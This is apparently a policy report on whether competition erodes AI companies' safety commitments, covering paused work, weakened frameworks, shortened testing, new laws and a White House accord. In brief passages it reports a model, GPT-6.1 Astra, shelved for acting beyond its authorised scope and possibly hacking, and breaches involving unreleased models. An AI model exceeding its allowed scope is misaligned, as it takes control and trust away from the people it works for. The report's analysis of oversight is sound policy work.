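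Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Amodei's essay was nearly 4,000 words long, so he may well have started it before the resignation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts but that some of this might be "PR and marketing" before the companies' listings. That motive seems unlikely for Coxon, who according to NDTV left before his equity had vested.

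Employees are most effective when many of them want one specific thing. In 2018, Google's staff wanted the company out of Project Maven, and Google declined to renew the contract. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about the direction of the whole industry, a concern that no single company can resolve by dropping a contract.

Anthropic's stock market listing made thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper, but most holders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, a period that ends in mid-May 2027. Until then, an employee who publicly alarms investors may reduce the value of their own savings. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable equity took the chief executive's side. Once Anthropic's employees can sell, many will have enough money to resign without worrying about the next job, which could make them freer to object. Some of those who care most about safety may leave.

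### What business customers pay for

A business that lets an AI agent work in its systems needs the agent to do only what it was told. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly kept off the market because it failed to stay within its authorised scope, a fault that customers would have noticed and resented. Customers can also leave quickly. Anthropic told investors that many of its customers have no long-term contract and may stop spending "at any time and for any reason".

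Customers do react when a supplier looks unreliable. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, companies that had built entirely on its GPT-4 model looked for a second supplier, and TheWrap describes Anthropic as ready to take their business. But they were worried that OpenAI might collapse, rather than about the safety of its models.

In August, models that anyone can download handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13 percent in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent. Customers evidently use cheap models for a lot of work and pay much more for some of it. The figures don't show whether they are paying for Claude's reliability or simply for its ability. Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" safe and trustworthy AI. Comparing equally capable models could test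 that claim.

Customers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A company buying a coding assistant gains little from protections against biological weapons and nothing from a ban on surveilling strangers. If a safeguard sometimes blocks legitimate work, the customer may prefer a model without it. Demand for reliability therefore supports some safety commitments more than others, and it gives the least support to usage restrictions such as Anthropic's two military exceptions.

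### Whether the pauses count against the ethics tax

OpenAI more than once stopped work that its competitors could continue. This refutes the crude version of the argument, that competition always makes a company go faster. It is weaker evidence against the more careful version, that commitments weaken when keeping them hurts the company, because a pause after an accident may not hurt the company at all.

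An accident can make a safety pause financially worthwhile for a company without changing its ethics. For example, a short pause might cost a company 1 unit of money and a breach 20. Before its first accident, the company thinks the chance of a breach is 2 percent. Even a pause that removed the entire risk would save only 0.4 on average, so the company doesn't pause. After an accident, it raises its estimate to 15 percent. A pause that halves the risk would now save 1.5 on average, so the company pauses. If a quiet year then persuades it that the chance has fallen back to 2 percent, it will stop pausing.

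The two completed pauses at OpenAI fit this pattern well, because they followed a public embarrassment and ended within weeks. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before releasing the model. But those tests came after a summer of breaches, and a model that exceeds its instructions would also have been a poor product.

Companies sometimes take precautions before any visible harm. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at cybersecurity work, before the summer's breaches became public. The company's protections against chemical and biological weapons didn't follow an accident either. But companies do seem to stop more work, and more suddenly, after visible harm. That is a serious weakness where the first accident could be a catastrophe, because it would then be too late to correct an estimate of the risk.

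A much better test would be a company keeping up a long pause while a rival releases comparable models and takes its customers. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September could be such a test, depending on how long it lasted and how much business the company lost meanwhile.

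## Whether commitments weaken over time across the industry

Individual cases can support opposing views of the ethics tax. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, while OpenAI stopped work that its rivals could continue. Several research groups have tried to avoid this problem by examining many companies at once.

### How to measure erosion

Researchers can compare earlier and later versions of a company's policy, score its conduct against its promises, or measure how long it tests a model and how soon it publishes the results. Policy texts are public, but they don't show what a company does. Its conduct matters more, and outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to disclose.

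A company may also loosen a rule because it has learned more, for example that a test measures nothing useful. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some commitments seemed to have weakened without a clear justification. They added that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies list and explain their changes.

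A company can hardly break a promise as vague as one to "advance privacy". High compliance with such a promise therefore shows little, and the company never needs to weaken it.

Retreats from safety commitments also get more attention than additions to them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, reported that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause and that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks. Axios mentioned only the retreat in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

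Expert opinion cannot replace these records. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, and competition between developers tied for the highest expected severity over the next five years. The experts were predicting harm, and most had no inside knowledge of how companies treat their commitments.

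### Old and new frameworks compared

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed comparison of policy texts, traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. It counted only changes to what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, who would be told or what would follow.

Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted new commitments separately.

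| Company and number of revisions | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Naver (1) | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 230 | 77 | 173 |

(The first two columns add up to 307, one more than the total Zhu gives in the text.)

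If additions count as improvements, improvements outnumber weakenings 250 to 230. But that result depends on Meta, which added 57 commitments in a single revision. Without Meta, weakenings outnumber improvements 219 to 180. Neither count is weighted by importance, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts the same as a promise to review a document every year.

Anthropic's total may be large partly because it has the longest record of revisions and Zhu traced two of its biggest. The count leaves out five smaller revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Zhu examined one of these five separately and found material changes to only five of 61 commitments.

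Some commitments have weakened in ways that are easy to miss. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds was AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Google's announcement of the next version said it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but that version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

Zhu also checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed the changes. Eight revisions came with an account, but these accounts omitted either the change or its direction, or both, for 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Readers who rely on company announcements will therefore get too favorable a picture, though headlines may give too negative a one.

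Zhu recorded the direction of each change but did not judge whether new evidence justified it, so the 75 percent is not an estimate of erosion. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share to 70 percent. Claude models did much of the coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and nobody else coded them independently.

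The study gives no sign that weakening is speeding up. The share was 78 percent in revisions completed before 2026 and 72 percent in those completed since.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the team then settled the disagreements.

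The average score was 53 percent, ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. Apple had signed a year after the first group. A missing document counted as a failure, so a company that did the work without publishing it got no credit. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because publishing details of the defences can weaken them. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on weight security.

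The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies passed by default because they made no such models. All sixteen also passed the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues thought the market already encouraged. A company has to describe a model to sell it, so keeping that promise involves no ethics tax.

The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether compliance rose or fell. It does show that well before the retreats of 2026, there was no public evidence that companies were meeting a large share of their commitments. Some of what looks like erosion may be promises that companies never fully carried out.

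The next promises were more specific. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due before a summit in France in February 2025.

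Days after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Meta and xAI had published documents by then, so the complaint against them concerned what the documents contained.

By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six signatories had published nothing, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung as having published only related documents, not a framework for severe risks. Nine of the twelve companies specified in their frameworks when they would halt deployment, and eight specified when they would halt development. The Seoul commitments covered both, so only eight of the twenty signatories had put the full promise to halt, the most expensive of those commitments,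 into a framework.

By June 2026, four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two signatories, Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework two years after the Seoul summit.

### Safety grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year, which makes it the closest thing to a regular record of companies' conduct. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades.

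The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment of AI companies, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C and the five other companies a D+ or lower, including a failing grade for Meta (*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*). Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the winter 2025 edition were above a C.

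| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Over the latest half-year, four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. OpenAI's drop may be tiny, since its score of 2.28 just missed the 2.3 that the institute counts as a C+, and the institute calls it a C+ in one place in the index. xAI's drop was larger, although part of it may be because the company did not answer the institute's survey for the first time.

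Since 2024, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all improved their grades, even though the panel says all four have retreated from their commitments to pause. A company can test more, publish more and protect whistleblowers better while giving up its promise to pause, which would have cost it the most.

Small changes in these grades mean little because the summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, the panel gained a member, and the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a grade partly measures agreement with the institute's aims. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before that summer's breaches and pauses.

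### Shorter tests and late reports

The effect of competition shows most directly in testing time, because a company in a hurry can shorten its tests without changing its written policy. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

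In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some of OpenAI's testers now had only days to test models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for tests that software can run thousands of times overnight, but less convincing for dangers that people discover by working with a model for weeks.

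Safety reports have also come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a rather thin first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model. The same spring, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

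xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report about six weeks later. An adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before the release. Without a report, nobody outside could check the results. xAI had also missed its own deadline that May for a finished safety framework, which it published in August.

These cases show that companies sometimes put speed ahead of their safety commitments, but don't establish a trend. The cases became known because journalists or critics noticed something wrong, while safety reports published on time rarely make the news. A fair test would record how long each major release was tested and when its safety report was published, including for releases that drew no criticism. It would also record how thorough the tests were, since a company that automates its tests could finish sooner and learn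 more.

### What companies have added

The number of companies with a framework rose from one in September 2023 to three by May 2024 and twelve by the end of 2025.

Companies have also followed their frameworks by accepting the burden of extra safeguards before they had proof of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security and filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. It had not shown that the model crossed the danger threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology.

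Outside testing has also grown. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024, only two of the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements to share non-public information with the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with established partnerships for outside testing, and reported that Meta had increased its outside testing.

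It is doubtful that these tests are independent. The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their testers, and OpenAI said outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve frameworks in 2025 promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

### Is there a "race to the top"?

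Anthropic argues that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices because customers, staff or governments come to expect them. If every rival copied a restriction, the ethics tax on that restriction would disappear.

Anthropic's example may explain only part of the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first one only three months after Anthropic, when no government required it, but METR had been promoting the idea to several developers, so OpenAI might have published one anyway. Commitments to governments better explain many of the later frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the days before the February 2025 deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit.

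The twelve frameworks differ widely, which suggests that rivals have not copied good practice in detail. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 percent.

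Some of the missing practices need no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for its framework, only G42 had a formal management committee for AI risk, and OpenAI's internal safety advisory group had no close equivalent elsewhere. The median governance score was 20 percent, but a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75 percent. Technical difficulty doesn't explain that gap, because companies can copy these roles and committees much more easily than a new method for measuring danger.

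Zhu found that Anthropic was the only developer to publish redlines, which mark the changes between versions of a policy and take almost no effort to produce. But Anthropic didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

There are some signs that companies copy each other's safety commitments. Google DeepMind's framework now covers misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's covers loss of control, which other developers had dealt with earlier. However, both companies made these changes as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may have influenced them as much as competition did.

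Companies can also copy each other's retreats from safety commitments, as the spread of competitor clauses in 2025 may show. A Future of Life Institute reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat in 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The available evidence supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim, since its example probably helped make frameworks normal, but rivals have been slow to adopt the parts that would constrain them.

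### A precedent from the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members' plants with those of non-members over roughly a decade.

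Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Once it was running, members also reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

AI companies face the same temptation because they also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats this as a collective action problem. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for signatories that ignore them. The chemical study also found that members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, which is a reason not to treat the number of AI companies with frameworks as a measure of safety.

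The comparison with the chemical industry has limits. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent in the White House study, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The better performers seem to have joined, the reverse of the pattern in chemicals, though the forum's members are also among the largest companies and have the most staff to write documents. King and Lenox could measure pollution plant by plant, but there is no equivalent register of AI risk, so an AI company that signed and did nothing more would be harder to catch.

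Pollution may also be the wrong outcome to compare. A later study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. An accident hurts the company that has it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary rules will do more to prevent breaches that embarrass the company than harms that fall on others.

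### The main changes

The table lists the main changes to testing, reporting and safety frameworks. It leaves out limits on military use, most of which loosened between 2024 and 2026.

| Company | Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | First framework, with a duty to pause | Stronger | Preparing for catastrophic risks |
| Sixteen companies | May 2024 | Promise at Seoul to publish frameworks and respect risk limits | Stronger | Agreement with governments |
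| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adoption of safeguards may depend on other developers | Weaker | Some safeguards do little good unless widely adopted |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro released before its safety report | Weaker | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Competitor clause added | Weaker | Rivals may release dangerous models without safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reported April 2025 | Some tests cut to days | Weaker | Automation made testing more efficient |
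| Anthropic | May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Stronger | It couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as "High" risk in biology | Stronger | Precaution |
| xAI | July 2025 | Grok 4 released before its safety report | Weaker | None given |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Firm duty to pause dropped, public risk reports added | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting | Unclear tests, hostile politics, competitors |
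| Meta | 2026 | 57 commitments added to its framework | Mostly stronger | Unclear |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Closer monitoring of its most capable training runs | Stronger | Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible hacking ability |

Companies mostly strengthened their safety practices after a government asked them to, a test gave a worrying result or something went wrong. All three revisions that loosened a framework's requirements, at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, cited what other developers do. They affected safeguards or pauses that could put a company behind its rivals, which are the commitments the ethics tax argument predicts will weaken. The shorter tests and late reports also saved time, but no company blamed competition for them.

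Companies' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives. A company that loosens a promise for its own convenience can blame its rivals, and one that rushes a test has an incentive to call it efficiency. The dates are harder to dispute, and they show companies adding safeguards and loosening promises in the same years. For example, OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025 and applied its strictest biological safeguards to date three months later.

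## Laws and joint agreements that put the cost on every company

If a safeguard puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that lack it, a law can remove the disadvantage by requiring the rivals to adopt it too. But many AI safety laws only require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it. The company decides what the policy contains, so it can drop a safeguard it finds too expensive by publishing a weaker policy. Such a law may also discourage ambitious promises, because breaking one becomes illegal. If the law instead sets a minimum level of safety for every company, no company can weaken its policy below that level.

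### The laws now in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

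SB 53 makes it harder for companies to revise a policy quietly, and every large developer has to pay for the paperwork. But the cost of the safeguards themselves still depends on what each company promises. Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause in February, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require the company to keep that commitment.

Two other California laws that took effect in 2026 are less relevant to the problem. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 deals with watermarks on AI-generated content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

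New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have set a minimum standard by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor left out the ban. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

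The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the duties "raise the floor on safety practices in a coordinated manner".

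Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, roughly what Anthropic will take in this year, the maximum is $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is about ten minutes of revenue for the same company.

However, the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice under which each company sets its own risk limits and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. A signatory can still weaken a safeguard, but only as far as the Commission accepts.

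### Attempts to override state law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's other efforts against them. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws.

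Federal pressure can still affect what states pass. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill there that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and follow them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee unanimously but died in the state Senate. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

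The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, said this would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. Her November rewrite would let stronger state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not endorsed the change.

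### Bills that would set a minimum

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the rewritten FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER sets no binding safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

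The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Regulators could also put "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would make every covered company bear the cost of going slower. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs, a sponsor of the bill, as wanting Americans' safety never to depend "on a company's promise". Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately.

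A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would remove a disadvantage for companies that volunteer for government review. A June executive order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. A company that takes part may reach the market up to a month later than one that doesn't. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would make a 30-day review by the National Security Agency compulsory, with a possible 30-day extension. Every covered developer would then face the same wait.

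The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill has large gaps. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company hasn't offered to others. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if an operator earned $500 million from a system in the previous year, so it wouldn't cover newly released systems.

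| Law or bill | Costs it spreads | Can a company lower its own standard? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publishing a policy, reporting incidents | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Testing, reducing risks, security | Only as far as the Commission tolerates | In force |
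| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, outside audits | Yes, since it sets no binding safety standards | Being rewritten |
| MONITOR Act | Waiting for approval to release a model | Not below what approval requires | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, minimum standards, possibly slower progress | Not below the government's minimum | Discussion draft |

Democrats will control Congress from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks winning those votes would be hard without weakening the rules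 until they were not especially useful, but sees a better chance for modest measures such as incident reporting.

### What the companies have agreed to

AI companies can also agree on common rules without a law. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" took up this idea in July 2026, and in September Amodei proposed three steps in "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. If both companies keep their word, having evaluators won't put Anthropic at a disadvantage to OpenAI, its closest rival. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit him to any of the steps.

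Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions but argued that the law should require them at every company. A pledge by two companies does not bind a third that refuses to join, and either of the two can withdraw.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to introduce internal controls, set up teams to run them, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee those teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, and he has encouraged the industry's "self-policing" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

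Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump created the force in October under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should "aim" to meet by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

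Two months after the signing, the accord had mainly produced a timetable. If the companies meet it, all six will pay for an audit, so none can save money by skipping one while a more careful rival pays. But each company sets the standards it is audited against, so it could still choose lenient ones and pass.

### How competition law limits an agreement to slow down

Amodei's second step, coordinating the pace of progress, could be illegal. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it is especially strict about deals between competitors to limit output. If several AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as an ordinary cartel. The FTC has also treated an invitation to collude as illegal even when nobody accepted it, so a public offer to pause if rivals do the same carries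 some legal risk.

A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous and said such arguments should be made to Congress.

Felstead distinguishes several kinds of cooperation between AI companies, which carry very different legal risks. Testing each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, doesn't reduce what either company sells. Neither does telling a rival about a safety incident, provided the companies don't also exchange prices or launch plans. An agreement to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold is legally much riskier, though it is also the kind that would address the cost of delay.

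The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in 2024, the same year that Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation. Felstead points out that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating, and proposes new guidance or legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. In the meantime, companies can pause independently. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

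### Making companies pay for risk

The law could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of prescribing safeguards. Careless companies would then expect to pay more than careful ones, and would lose some of the advantage they gain by skimping on safety. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company with assets of 50 has a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth 500. The expected damage is 5, but the company can't lose more than 50, so its expected loss is only 0.5. A safeguard costing 1 that halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by 2.5 but save the company only 0.25, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

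Compulsory insurance for the full 500 would change that. If the premium matched the risk, the safeguard would cut the premium from 5 to 2.5, saving the company more than the safeguard costs. Every developer would have to buy cover, and the riskiest would pay the most.

Insurance rewards a careful company only if the insurer can tell it from a careless one and charge it a lower premium. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout proposes a narrow requirement that AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. The proposal would also ban each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

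The government might still have to cover losses too large for the insurance industry. No payment could compensate for a disaster that killed everyone. Liability also does little about harm that the law permits, including the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

### What a government customer can still demand

None of the current laws or agreements would have protected Anthropic in February. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, and the White House accord concerns whether companies can monitor and control their models. A company can comply with all three and still sell the Pentagon a model with no usage restrictions.

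Unlike a law that puts the cost on every company, the Pentagon's procurement policy puts it only on those that refuse its "any lawful use" clause, which applies to every AI supplier.

Congress could limit what the Pentagon may do with the models it buys. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that Schiff's HALO Act, unveiled in June, would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and require records of how the military selected its targets.

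These bills would put much of what Anthropic asked for into law, so no rival could win a contract by offering weaker safeguards on those points. The surveillance limits need careful wording. Senator Adam Schiff wants to protect Americans from "unlawful domestic surveillance" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), but Anthropic was worried about surveillance that is currently lawful. A ban on unlawful surveillance would help only if the bill also changed what the law allows.

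In March, Schiff was considering attaching his proposal to the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). That would improve its chances of passing, since Congress passes a defence bill every year and presidents are reluctant to veto one. In November, lawmakers were still trying to attach chip export rules to this year's bill.

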